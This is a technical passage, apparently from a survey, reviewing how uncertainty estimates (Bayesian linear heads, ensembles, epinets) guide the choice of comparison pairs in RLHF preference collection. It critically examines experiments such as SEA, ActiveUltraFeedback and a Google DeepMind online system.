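The next table compares sizes for 4,096 features. The ensemble of ten heads follows Dwaracherla and colleagues, and each head has two hidden layers of 128 units. The ensemble of a hundred follows Asghari and colleagues. Each of its trained heads has two layers of 1,024 units and is paired with a fixed prior head that has two layers of 256. The epinet uses the ImageNet layer sizes, and its prior part has the same shape as its trainable part. The last column counts multiplications for one update, or one gradient step, on one comparison.

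| Uncertainty model | Stored numbers | Distinct reward functions | Multiplications per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian head, full covariance | 17 million | Unlimited | 34 million |
| Ten small heads | 5.4 million | 10 | 32 million |
| Hundred heads with priors | 636 million | 100 | 3.4 billion |
| Epinet | 0.4 million | Unlimited | 1.7 million per index |

The covariance matrix is therefore about three times as large as the ten heads but much smaller than the hundred. Asghari and colleagues say their heads add well under 5% to the language model's nine billion weights. With 4,096 features, the heads would add about 7%. With the layer sizes they give, the increase stays below 5% only if the embedding has fewer than about 2,600 entries.

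Even so, running a language model with eight billion weights over one 200-token response takes roughly 500 times as many multiplications as updating all hundred heads once. Repeated gradient steps narrow the gap. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried up to 100 steps per batch, each on 32 stored comparisons. Taking 100 steps multiplies the computation for ten heads by 100, whereas a rank-one update is done only once.

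The epinet's large savings on ImageNet came from replacing a hundred complete networks. It would save much less where the heads share one language model, because ten small heads add only about 0.06% to the model's nine billion weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues still expect other epistemic architectures to balance computation and accuracy better than their ensemble.

A small ensemble also gives noisy variance estimates. If the members are independent Gaussian draws, a variance estimated from ten of them is typically off by about 47%, and one estimated from a hundred by about 14%. Maximum-variance selection picks the pair with the largest estimate among many, so it tends to favor pairs whose variance the ensemble overestimates. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 30 indices for each estimate, but with ten heads these gave at most ten different values.

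Thompson sampling with an ensemble has a related problem near the end of learning. Suppose each of ten members independently ranks the same response first with probability 90%. All ten agree 35% of the time, and then every attempt to draw a different second response fails. If each attempt used a fresh posterior draw instead, 30 attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time.

### Curved rewards and moving features

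Suppose raters like jokes in replies to casual prompts and dislike them in replies to formal ones, and that one feature measures humour and another measures the prompt's formality. Two responses to the same prompt have the same formality value, which cancels when their scores are subtracted, so a linear head must give humour the same weight for every prompt. A neural head can combine the two features before the subtraction. A linear head could also capture this preference if the language model's embedding already contained such a combination, or if training the layers beneath the head created one. Asghari and colleagues found that replacing the linear head with a neural one did not improve their methods without uncertainty estimates, all of which also trained those layers. Neural heads may be more useful when the features are frozen.

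An ensemble or epinet that takes only the features as input cannot distinguish responses with identical features, such as G and H in the earlier example. The ImageNet epinet partly avoided this because some of its fixed prior networks took the image itself as input. Prior networks that took the response text as input could likewise assign uncertainty to the difference between G and H. But the epinet's trainable part would still receive only the features, which are the same for G and H, so labels could not remove that uncertainty unless the features changed.

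An ensemble has no covariance matrix to convert when the features change. In each batch, Asghari and colleagues first train the point-estimate head together with the layers beneath it. They then freeze those layers and take a gradient step on each of the hundred trained heads, so the heads gradually adjust to the new features.

This does not guarantee that the heads' disagreement stays accurate. Old comparisons affect the heads only through the weights learned from them, and training on new comparisons can erase that effect. The prior heads also have fixed weights but changing inputs, so the reward they add to a given response changes, and the trained heads must learn to offset it again. An epinet would have the same problem. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) notes that neither neural ensembles with priors nor epinets have the regret guarantees known for linear ensembles.

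### Conditions that favour each model

A Bayesian head works well when the features are frozen and have a few thousand dimensions, and the reward is close to linear in them. Its advantage is largest early on, because it computes every covariance directly from the comparisons and has little to tune besides the prior's strength and the scale of the features. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned their ensemble's learning rate, regularisation, number of gradient steps and output scale. More gradient steps helped maximum-variance selection, but beyond a certain point they made the other methods overfit and perform worse. Someone collecting their first few thousand labels may not have enough held-out data to tune all these settings.

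An ensemble is easier to use than a Bayesian linear head when the language model beneath it is also being trained, because the ensemble's heads can take gradient steps along with the model. An ensemble also suits rewards that a linear head cannot represent. Ten heads can be enough for Thompson sampling if the candidate set rarely contains more than a few responses that could plausibly be the best, but maximum-variance selection benefits from a hundred. When raters are as noisy as the simulated ones, giving each head its own noisy labels is an easy precaution against overconfidence.

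An epinet makes the most sense when the selection rule needs many draws or when separate heads would use too much memory, for instance if each needed several transformer layers of its own. The designer must choose the index dimension and the form and scale of the prior, and should check the joint loss before using the epinet's uncertainty estimates to select pairs.

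## Exploration experiments with a fixed language model

In 2024, two groups tested learners that used language-model features and let uncertainty guide their choices. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues gave the learner a Bayesian linear head and let it observe rewards directly. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble instead of the Bayesian head and trained the learner on comparisons. The range of options stayed the same in both experiments because no language model was learning to write better responses.

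### Moderating comments with a Bayesian head

Felicioni and colleagues turned four datasets of labelled texts into bandit problems. The learner reads a text and either publishes it or holds it back. Holding it back always earns 0.5. Publishing earns 1 if the text is harmless and −0.5 if it is toxic, so publishing has the higher expected reward when the probability of toxicity is below one third.

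The results appear only as curves of average regret, without figures. The rewards do fix a scale, however, because they determine the regret per text of two learners that ignore the text altogether:

| Task | Texts | Share counted as toxic | Regret if never publishing | Regret if always publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech comments | 136,000 | 36% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Film reviews (negative = toxic) | 50,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
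| Offensive tweets | 14,000 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hateful tweets | 13,000 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

A greedy learner can easily get stuck in these tasks because it learns nothing about a text it holds back. If early losses push its estimates for publishing below 0.5, it stops publishing and never collects the data that would correct them. Felicioni and colleagues show a run in which the greedy learner kept choosing a worse action while a Thompson learner balanced its choices better. The greedy learner's regret also varied widely between runs. In preference collection, the learner usually gets some information from a pair of responses unless they are near-duplicates, so exploration may have a larger advantage in these tasks than it does there.

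The learner's network was GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Its final hidden state for the last token, a vector of 768 numbers, fed a linear layer that predicted the reward of each of the two actions, which stayed the same throughout the experiment. The learner handled 32 texts per step for 100 steps. After each step, it trained every weight in the network on the newest batch, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights.

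A greedy learner competed with four versions of Thompson sampling:

- Dropout switches off a random 10% of the network's units during each choice, which yields a different reward function each time and needs no extra computation.
- Diagonal Laplace gives every weight in the network its own variance and ignores all covariances.
- Last-layer Laplace keeps a full covariance matrix, but only for the last layer. This is the neural-linear method with numerical scores.
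- An epinet with one hidden layer of 256 units takes a random index of 32 numbers.

Felicioni and colleagues left out ensembles because each member would have needed its own fine-tuned copy of the network.

Their last-layer version takes two shortcuts. The precision matrix mixes features from different versions of the network, as in Neural-LinUCB. The centre of the posterior comes from ordinary gradient training rather than the regression formula.

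Even so, last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four tasks, averaged over 20 runs. The epinet did slightly worse but also beat the greedy learner on every task. Diagonal Laplace did very well on the hate-speech comments but only matched the greedy learner on film reviews. Dropout beat the greedy learner on the hate-speech comments and the hateful tweets and roughly matched it on the other two tasks.

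After tuning, last-layer Laplace and greedy choice had the same training loss and penalty strength, so they differed only in whether they drew the last layer's weights at random before choosing. The comparison between last-layer Laplace and the epinet is less even, because Felicioni and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for each Laplace version and three for each of the other methods. Among the Laplace settings that did about equally well, they picked those with the largest variances to encourage exploration. They did all the tuning on the hate-speech comments, which may be why diagonal Laplace did best there.

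Two further experiments varied the network. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, last-layer Laplace again had the lowest regret, though this was tested only on the hateful tweets. A greedy learner built on a small transformer, with seven million weights and no pretraining, got stuck on poor actions in all four tasks. This result does not separate the effects of size and pretraining, but it fits the view that a bandit learner cannot learn good text features from a few thousand rewards. In a third experiment, which varied the dropout rate, the 10% used in GPT-2's pretraining worked best.

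This is the most direct evidence that a Bayesian linear head on language-model features can guide exploration well. But the learner received rewards rather than preferences, and it saw the exact reward of every published text, whereas raters' choices are noisy. It also chose between two fixed actions, each with its own weights, rather than judging newly written responses with one shared reward function.

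### Double Thompson sampling with Gemini Nano

Dwaracherla and colleagues took their prompts from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. For each prompt in a batch of 32, a frozen Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses. An ensemble of ten small networks then estimated each response's reward from Nano's last-layer embedding.

The researchers built the simulated rater from a larger model, Gemini Pro. They added a linear reward head and trained the whole model on Anthropic's human preference data. It then predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly. They sampled each of the simulated rater's choices from the Bradley-Terry model. Because Pro is much larger than Nano, the rater's preferences could be more complex than the learner could represent, as with human raters.

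The study compared four selection rules. Passive sampling, infomax and double Thompson sampling work as described in earlier sections. The fourth, Boltzmann exploration, uses a single reward model and picks candidate $n$ with probability

$$q_n \propto e^{r_n/\tau},$$

where $r_n$ is the candidate's estimated reward. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly greedy. Of the eight temperatures tried, the low ones did best. Boltzmann exploration was also the strongest of the rules that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried without uncertainty estimates.

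Win rate measures each learner's progress. The learner answered 2,048 new prompts, each time choosing the response it ranked highest among 100 from Nano. The simulated rater then gave its probability of preferring that response to a single ordinary response from Nano, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Averaged over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far short of it. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

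A ratio like this can be large even when the difference in quality is small. If passive sampling gained only one percentage point between 3,000 and 30,000 comparisons, a rule that was one point better than passive sampling at 3,000 would also show a tenfold saving. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the gains in win rate as large, but they plot them without giving numbers.

They also suggest that the saving grows with the amount of data and might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. They base this on a plot of the number of comparisons each alternative needs against the number double Thompson sampling needs. They call the curves concave, but the curves would have to bend upwards for the saving to grow. They concede that the plots are inconclusive, and every win rate in the experiment appeared to level off.

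The cause of the levelling off matters for anyone who wants to replace the ensemble with a linear head. Dwaracherla and colleagues point to the reward model's limited capacity. But in a separate test, they widened a single reward model's hidden layers from 128 units to as many as 2,048 and saw no substantial improvement. The frozen features may limit the reward model more than its width does. Another possible cause is that the learners trained only on their latest 3,200 comparisons. With frozen features, a Bayesian head would retain information from all the comparisons.

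Infomax may have fallen behind because it uses labels on poor responses, like E and F in the earlier example. Another possible cause is the formula in the published algorithm, which computes the preference probability as one reward divided by the sum of the two. This equals the Bradley-Terry probability only if the rewards have been exponentiated first. If the code used the formula without exponentiating them, infomax was choosing pairs by the wrong quantity.

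Double Thompson sampling used ten networks and Boltzmann exploration used one, so they differed in more than how they chose pairs. Averaging ten networks might also help in picking the final answer. The joint-loss check described earlier suggests that this effect was small, since the ensemble's advantage in joint loss did not extend to ordinary losses. Infomax and double Thompson sampling both used the ensemble, so the gap between them reflects the selection rule and the settings tuned for it.

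Double Thompson sampling improved as the ensemble grew to about ten members, but adding more helped very little. For features of this size, the linear theory calls for thousands of members. A learner that only has to choose among 100 candidates from one language model evidently needs far fewer.

The study supports choosing pairs by epistemic uncertainty, at least for learning one simulated rater's preferences, since the same rater supplied the labels and judged the results. The study did not test a Bayesian linear head, so we can't tell from its results whether one would have done better or worse than the ensemble.

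### A larger test that favoured other pairs

Two years later, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reported much less favourable results for double Thompson sampling. The goal of this experiment was instead to produce a preference dataset on which others could train new models. Thirty open-weight language models each answered every prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated the rewards. A selection rule then chose one pair of answers per prompt, and a large language model judged the pair.

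Melikidze and colleagues trained two models on each finished dataset, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned one by DPO and tested it on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They trained the other as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table gives the improvement over the starting model. They treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as significant.

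| Selection rule | DPO model, average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs in both columns. It found good responses, but it often paired two of about equal quality, and a new model learns little from such pairs. The two rules at the bottom of the table, both introduced in the paper, instead favor pairs that differ in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst response under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most.

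This result is compatible with the one from 2024 because the two studies measured different things. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how well the learner's own reward model picked the best of 100 responses, while Melikidze and colleagues measured how useful the collected pairs were to a different model. The training method also matters. Double Thompson sampling did very well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, once the dataset was large.

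Infomax's poor results deserve less weight because this version ignores covariances. It computes upper and lower bounds for each response separately, then chooses the pair with the widest range of possible preference probabilities. In the worked example, with bounds one standard deviation wide, it picks the poor pair B and D instead of A and D. An ensemble can avoid this problem by computing the reward difference within each member before measuring the spread across members.

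Melikidze and colleagues used only the ensemble and leave other ways of estimating uncertainty to later work.

### Bayesian heads on preference data

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) come closest to neural-linear Thompson sampling on comparisons in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They put a Laplace posterior on the last layer, about 512 weights, of a reward model built from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The last two layers of the network, about six million weights in all, kept training, but the posterior left out the uncertainty in all but the final 512.

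The first response in each pair is the best one under a posterior draw. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines how its rival is chosen. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule favours strong candidates, and at $\alpha = 0$ it picks the candidate whose chance of beating the first response is most uncertain. PairRM, a published reward model, acted as the rater. The baseline chose both responses at random. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons.

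| Choice of pair | 1,400 comparisons, three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Active choice did better in every case, but the evidence is weak. The smaller test used 500 comparisons, and that sample size alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points. The baseline also did slightly worse with two and a half times as much data, so some of the difference between the columns must be due to chance. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of any responses. They argue that a Laplace posterior is better founded and needs less computation than an ensemble, but they did not run an ensemble for comparison.

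*Reviving The Classics* (2025) also uses last-layer uncertainty to choose comparisons, without Thompson sampling. Its rule is D-optimal design, a classical method from statistics that makes the determinant of the precision matrix as large as possible. One comparison multiplies that determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top\Sigma z,$$

so for a single pair the rule is close to maximum-variance selection, with less weight on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. In the worked example it picks A against D as well. Applied to the last layer of a small nonlinear reward model, the rule performed strongly and stayed stable as the researchers changed the number of candidates and the width of the network. They conjecture that the features are already close to linear by that point. If so, a linear model of the uncertainty may be good enough for choosing pairs even when the rewards themselves need a nonlinear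 network.

### Choosing an agent's tools

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, applied the neural-linear idea with optimism to language-model agents. An agent of this kind alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool, such as a search function. OLIVIA leaves the language model frozen and takes over the choice of tool:

1. The language model writes its next piece of reasoning.
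2. OLIVIA reads the last-layer hidden state $u$ at the point where the model would name a tool.
3. Each tool $a$ has its own weights $\hat\theta_a$ and precision matrix $A_a$. OLIVIA calls the tool with the highest value of $\hat\theta_a^\top u + \alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1}u}$.
4. The system learns whether the task required that tool, as a reward of 1 or 0, and updates that tool's weights with the rank-one formula.

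A language model's output layer already scores each possible next token by a linear function of $u$, so OLIVIA replaces a fixed linear score with a learnable one. Each tool's weights start from the language model's embedding of the tool's name, which amounts to a prior with a nonzero mean.

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four benchmarks with two language models, running the tasks in three random orders. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the agent chose. CLIN is an earlier method in which the agent saves lessons from past tasks in a memory.

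| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, no learning | Qwen3-4B, CLIN | Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA | Mistral-7B, no learning | Mistral-7B, CLIN | Mistral-7B, OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

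OLIVIA had the best score in seven of the eight cases, on average 0.05 above the agent without learning and 0.03 above CLIN. Some of its lead over CLIN may come from learning after every tool call, whereas CLIN learns only after every task. In a synthetic test, giving OLIVIA feedback only at the end of each task cut its score from 0.536 to 0.323. The benchmark results also don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty bonus, because they include no version of OLIVIA without it.

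An example from ToolBench shows how slowly learning can start. In the third task of the stream, the agent was asked to shorten a web link and called six tools for films and music. When the same request came back as task 935, it made three more irrelevant calls before finding all three correct tools. The scale of the features may partly explain this. If $u$ has 4,096 entries of size about 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an untried tool gets a bonus of 6.4, while no reward exceeds 1. Calling the tool once in the same situation reduces its bonus to 0.1. Unless the starting weights strongly favour a tool, the agent will therefore try nearly every unused tool before it returns to one that worked.

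OLIVIA shows that a linear head with a full covariance matrix is practical on the hidden states of a current language model. Its rewards come from an answer key, so they lack the rater noise found in preference data. Its options are a fixed list of tools, each with separate weights, so what it learns about one tool does not carry over to another. A preference learner instead has to score new responses every time, using a single set of weights for all of them.

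### The missing head-to-head test

None of these experiments compares a Bayesian linear head with an ensemble on the same language-model features and the same rater comparisons. Felicioni and colleagues compared a Bayesian linear head with an epinet, but used observed rewards instead of rater comparisons. Menet and colleagues used a linear posterior on embeddings, but with numerical scores and without testing another uncertainty model. Cercola and colleagues used comparisons, but tested their method only against choosing pairs at random.

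Replacing Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble with a Bayesian head would not settle the matter, because it would change two things at once. Their ensemble members are nonlinear, and they represent uncertainty by disagreement. A test that separates the two needs four reward models:

| Source of uncertainty | Linear reward | Nonlinear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian posterior | Bayesian head on the frozen features | Laplace posterior on the last layer of a small network |
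| Disagreement | Ensemble of linear heads | Ensemble of small networks |

Differences between the rows would show the effect of how the learner computes uncertainty, and differences between the columns would show the value of a nonlinear reward. All four models should see the same prompts and candidate sets, use the same selection rule, keep the same comparisons in memory and get the same amount of tuning. Each also needs a passive version that learns from random pairs, because otherwise a model that only predicts better would appear to explore better. Training the same reward model on each learner's pairs, as Melikidze and colleagues did, would measure data quality directly.

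The first few thousand comparisons will probably be the most informative, because that is when a closed-form posterior should have its largest advantage over gradient-trained heads. Five seeds may be too few, since each learner needs about 16 runs to detect a difference between learners as large as the standard deviation across runs, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

A fixed language model makes so many runs practical because its candidates and their features never change, so researchers can compute them once. For 40,000 prompts with 100 candidates each and 4,096 features at two bytes per number, the features take up about 33 gigabytes. Every learner can then replay the same data without running the language model again. *RewardUQ* (2026), a unified framework for uncertainty-aware reward models, would suit such a test.

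## Exploration experiments in which the language model also learns

A system with a fixed language model cannot answer better than the best candidate that model writes. Training the model while labels come in removes this limit. If training raises the share of responses that take a promising approach from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-candidate sets with at least one such response rises from 15% to 81%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, notes that preference data need to come from the model being trained. Practitioners call such data on-policy.

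However, rewards are harder to model when the language model is also learning. The language model keeps producing new kinds of response and shifts towards those the reward model overrates. Its candidates may also become closer in quality. Raters choose the better response 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 but only 57% of the time when it is 0.3, so identifying the better response with the same confidence takes about 12 times as many labels at the smaller gap. If the reward model shares layers with a network that is still training, the reward model's features also change.

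### Thompson sampling with a learning language model

Liu and colleagues built SEA, short for sample-efficient alignment, to run Thompson sampling alongside language-model training. SEA avoids feature drift by computing its reward features with a separate, frozen model of 0.4 billion parameters. Twenty small networks on top of those features form the ensemble. The task is to summarise Reddit posts, and one round runs like this:

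1. The current language model samples 20 summaries of a post.
2. SEA picks one ensemble member at random and takes the summary with the highest reward under that member.
3. As its rival, SEA takes the summary whose chance of winning against it varies most across the ensemble.
4. A simulated rater chooses between the two.
5. The ensemble trains on random batches drawn from all the labels so far, and the language model trains on the newest ones.

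Step 3 is the version for paid raters. For live users, SEA picks the rival with another Thompson draw, which gives double Thompson sampling.

After the first 1,000 labels, SEA has a random ensemble member label about 30% of the pairs instead of the rater, and only the language model trains on these labels. Liu and colleagues argue that training it on rater labels alone would average out the ensemble's disagreements, whereas Thompson sampling needs candidates that score highly under each individual member. The extra labels also give the language model about 43% more training pairs per rater label, which may help for reasons unrelated to exploration.

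The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a budget of 50,000 labels, with three runs of each. A published reward model with eight billion parameters supplied the labels, always marking the summary with the higher score as preferred. The language model learned by DPO, IPO or SLiC, three losses that fit it directly to preferences. Each loss had an offline baseline and a passive online baseline. DPO had two more: APL, which picks pairs by the reward margin that DPO implies, and XPO, which adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss.

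SEA beat the offline and passive baselines for every model size and loss, and needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online DPO to reach the same win rates. Its advantage was much larger with DPO than with the other two losses. APL saved many labels with the smallest model but performed almost the same as passive sampling with the largest. XPO helped slightly with the smallest model but did not help with the larger ones.

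Ablation experiments on the smallest model tested SEA's components. Choosing pairs with the ensemble improved on passive sampling, and adding labels generated by the ensemble improved the results further. The methods ranked in the same order when the system sampled several summaries and returned the one with the highest estimated reward. A version with a fixed language model, like the system of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its ensemble had converged. This supports the idea that a fixed language model limits the gains from better reward estimates.

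SEA is the published method closest to neural-linear Thompson sampling among those that train the language model. It keeps its features fixed and models uncertainty in the head, so a Bayesian linear head could replace the ensemble without changing the rest of the loop. Liu and colleagues did not try this. The sign of the ensemble's regularisation term is worth checking before implementing SEA, because the published formula subtracts the distance from the starting weights. This would push the heads away from those weights, but the text describes a pull towards them.

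### The same rules judged in two ways

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing the pair, judging each by the responses it showed and the model it produced. The table also lists how often each rule would choose each pair in the worked example with candidates A to D.

| Rule | Pairs in the worked example | Quality of responses shown | Improvement of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
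| Double Thompson sampling | A–B 56%, A–D 23%, others 21% | Highest | Slowest |
| Thompson draw, then most uncertain rival | A–D 73%, A–B 22%, C–D 5% | Middle | Fastest |
| Most uncertain pair | A–D 100% | Lowest | Middle |

The mixed rule behaves much like maximum-variance selection on these four candidates. The two rules differ on pairs such as E and F, the two wrong-language responses from the earlier example. Maximum-variance selection may compare them, but the mixed rule almost never does, because one response in each pair it selects must be the best under some draw.

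Liu and colleagues say progress is slow under double Thompson sampling because its pairs are less informative and because two responses of similar quality produce a small training signal for the language model. The second reason is unrelated to uncertainty and fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that a new model learned little from pairs of about equal quality.

### The Google DeepMind system

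Asghari and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science. Their simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry model. Gemma generated its 16 candidates by sampling each token from the five most probable.

The reward model consists of a point-estimate head and the hundred-member ensemble described earlier. The point-estimate head supplies the rewards for training the language model, and only its training changes the layers beneath. The ensemble is used only to choose the pair with the largest variance in preference probability.

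The language model learns by a policy-gradient method. For a response $y$ and a rival $y'$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nu\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $\theta$ here stands for its weights, and $p$ is the reward model's estimate. The last term, with strength $\nu$, keeps the model close to $\bar\pi$, an anchor whose weights are a moving average of the model's own recent weights. Because the anchor moves, the greedy-sampling guarantee of Wu and colleagues, which assumes a fixed reference policy, does not apply.

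The small positive number $\epsilon$ is called the "affirmative nudge". Suppose the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of beating $y'$. The system updates on the pair in both orders, so without the nudge, $y$ gets a signal of 0.3 and $y'$ gets −0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become 0.35 and −0.25. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage but gives worse results than the nudge.

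They don't explain why the nudge works, but the algebra suggests a reason. If the model sampled from all tokens, adding a constant to every signal would not change the average update. Here it samples only from the five most probable tokens, whose total probability is $Z$, and at each position the nudge adds

$$\epsilon\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }5}\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{Z}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(v)=\epsilon\,\nabla\ln Z$$

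on average. It therefore moves probability towards the five most likely tokens, which could counteract a gradual leak into unlikely text. This calculation covers randomly sampled responses. The system also trains on responses selected for their high or low rewards, where the nudge may have other effects.

After each batch of labels, the language model trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then trains on 64 more prompts without new labels from the rater, using the two candidates per prompt that the reward model scores highest and the two it scores lowest. The reward model must therefore identify bad responses as well as good ones.

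Performance is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The full system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. In one example, a problem about walking speeds, the offline model makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the listed answers is correct, while the other model solves the problem correctly.

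### What the tenfold saving includes

The tenfold figure compares two systems that differ in much more than their use of uncertainty:

| Element | Offline RLHF | Plain online RLHF | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the responses for labelling | Starting model | Current model | Current model |
| Pair sent to the rater | Random | Random two of 16 | Most uncertain two of 16 |
| Pairs for training the language model | Random | Rated pair, plus best and worst candidates | Rated pair, plus best and worst candidates |
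| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point-estimate reward head | Linear | Linear | Two hidden layers |

The gap between the last two columns is the share due to uncertainty. The different reward head probably contributes little to it, since a nonlinear head did not improve the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they show the gap only as curves and don't report the saving from exploration separately. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, notes that plain online and periodic RLHF help but don't match the full system.

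Finding how many labels plain online RLHF needs to match the full system's win rate at 20,000 labels would separate the saving due to the online loop from the saving due to the choice of pairs. If it needed 50,000, for instance, the online loop would account for a factor of 4 and the choice of pairs for a further factor of 2.5.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that ADPO, which requests a label only when the reward gap is poorly estimated, halves the number of queries. It also reports that BAL-PM, which combines ensemble uncertainty with a measure of how varied the prompts are, reduces queries by 33% to 68%, a factor of about 1.5 to 3. Together with SEA's factor of 2 to 5, these results make it unlikely that uncertainty alone accounts for most of a tenfold saving, though the tasks and baselines differ.

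Even the gap between the two online curves doesn't show that the ensemble has to learn anything. Before any training, the ensemble, with its random heads, already tended to select pairs whose responses differed in meaning. A rule that picks the two candidates furthest apart in feature space would do something similar. Without that rule as a baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from tracking uncertainty and how much from avoiding near-duplicates.

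The untrained ensemble also responds to differences in style. One prompt asks for the main reason an article gives for a 1933 American executive order on gold. In the pair the ensemble is most uncertain about, both responses give the same reason, but one supports it with a list of background points and the other with a quotation from the article. A label on this pair would mostly show which kind of support raters prefer.

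### The projected thousandfold saving

The claim of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of offline RLHF and of the full system, where $n$ is the number of labels and each system has its own $a$ and $b$. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels in the full system grows as $n^k$, where $k$ is the full system's $b$ divided by the offline one. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies $k \approx 2.18$. If $k$ were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

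Both fitted curves approach a win rate of 100%, which is probably impossible to reach. If the starting model already answers "Positive." to a sentiment question and no better answer exists, a trained model can win at most half the time on that prompt. If 5% of prompts are like this, the win rate cannot exceed 97.5%. As both systems approach such a limit, the ratio of labels they need could become very large or shrink towards 1, depending on which curve flattens first. The measured tenfold saving doesn't depend on how the curves behave near the limit.

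### Simulated raters and missing replications

Neither SEA nor the Google DeepMind system learned from people during these experiments. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulator is a demanding test because it comes from a much larger model than Gemma 9B, so its preferences can be more complex than the policies they train. Even so, every label comes from a single reward function, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Real raters disagree with each other, and their preferences can form cycles.

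The simulator also supplies the labels and scores the final model. If it has a bias that people don't share, such as favoring a certain format, a more efficient learner will pick up that bias sooner and score higher for it. SEA's experiments have the same problem. Evaluating the final models with human raters, or at least with an unrelated reward model, would show how much of the improvement holds outside the simulator.

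Changing the rater can change the ranking of methods. When Liu and colleagues replaced their deterministic rater with GPT-4o-mini, results varied more between runs. APL learned fast at first, but passive sampling later overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished ahead of passive sampling. SEA still did best, which is some evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on one particular rater.

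Label counts also don't measure how long collection takes. An online system that updates after every 64 comparisons needs 313 rounds to collect 20,000. If raters take an hour over each round, collection lasts 13 days, whereas an offline system can send out all its comparisons at once. Larger batches would shorten collection, but the system would choose comparisons using less recent labels.

SEA's code is public, but Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Their prompts come from an internal collection, and they don't report the size of the nudge, the learning rates or any repeated runs. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The Weekly Salt considers the saving within the simulator the most solid part of the paper and doubts that the projected scaling would hold with real annotators, different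 prompts or stronger base models.

### Why the 2026 system uses infomax

In 2024, double Thompson sampling clearly beat infomax in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues. Three of those four researchers also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which uses infomax as its only exploration rule. The paper's justification is that the variance of the preference probability measures how informative a comparison is. It reports no test against double Thompson sampling and doesn't explain the change, so any explanation is conjecture.

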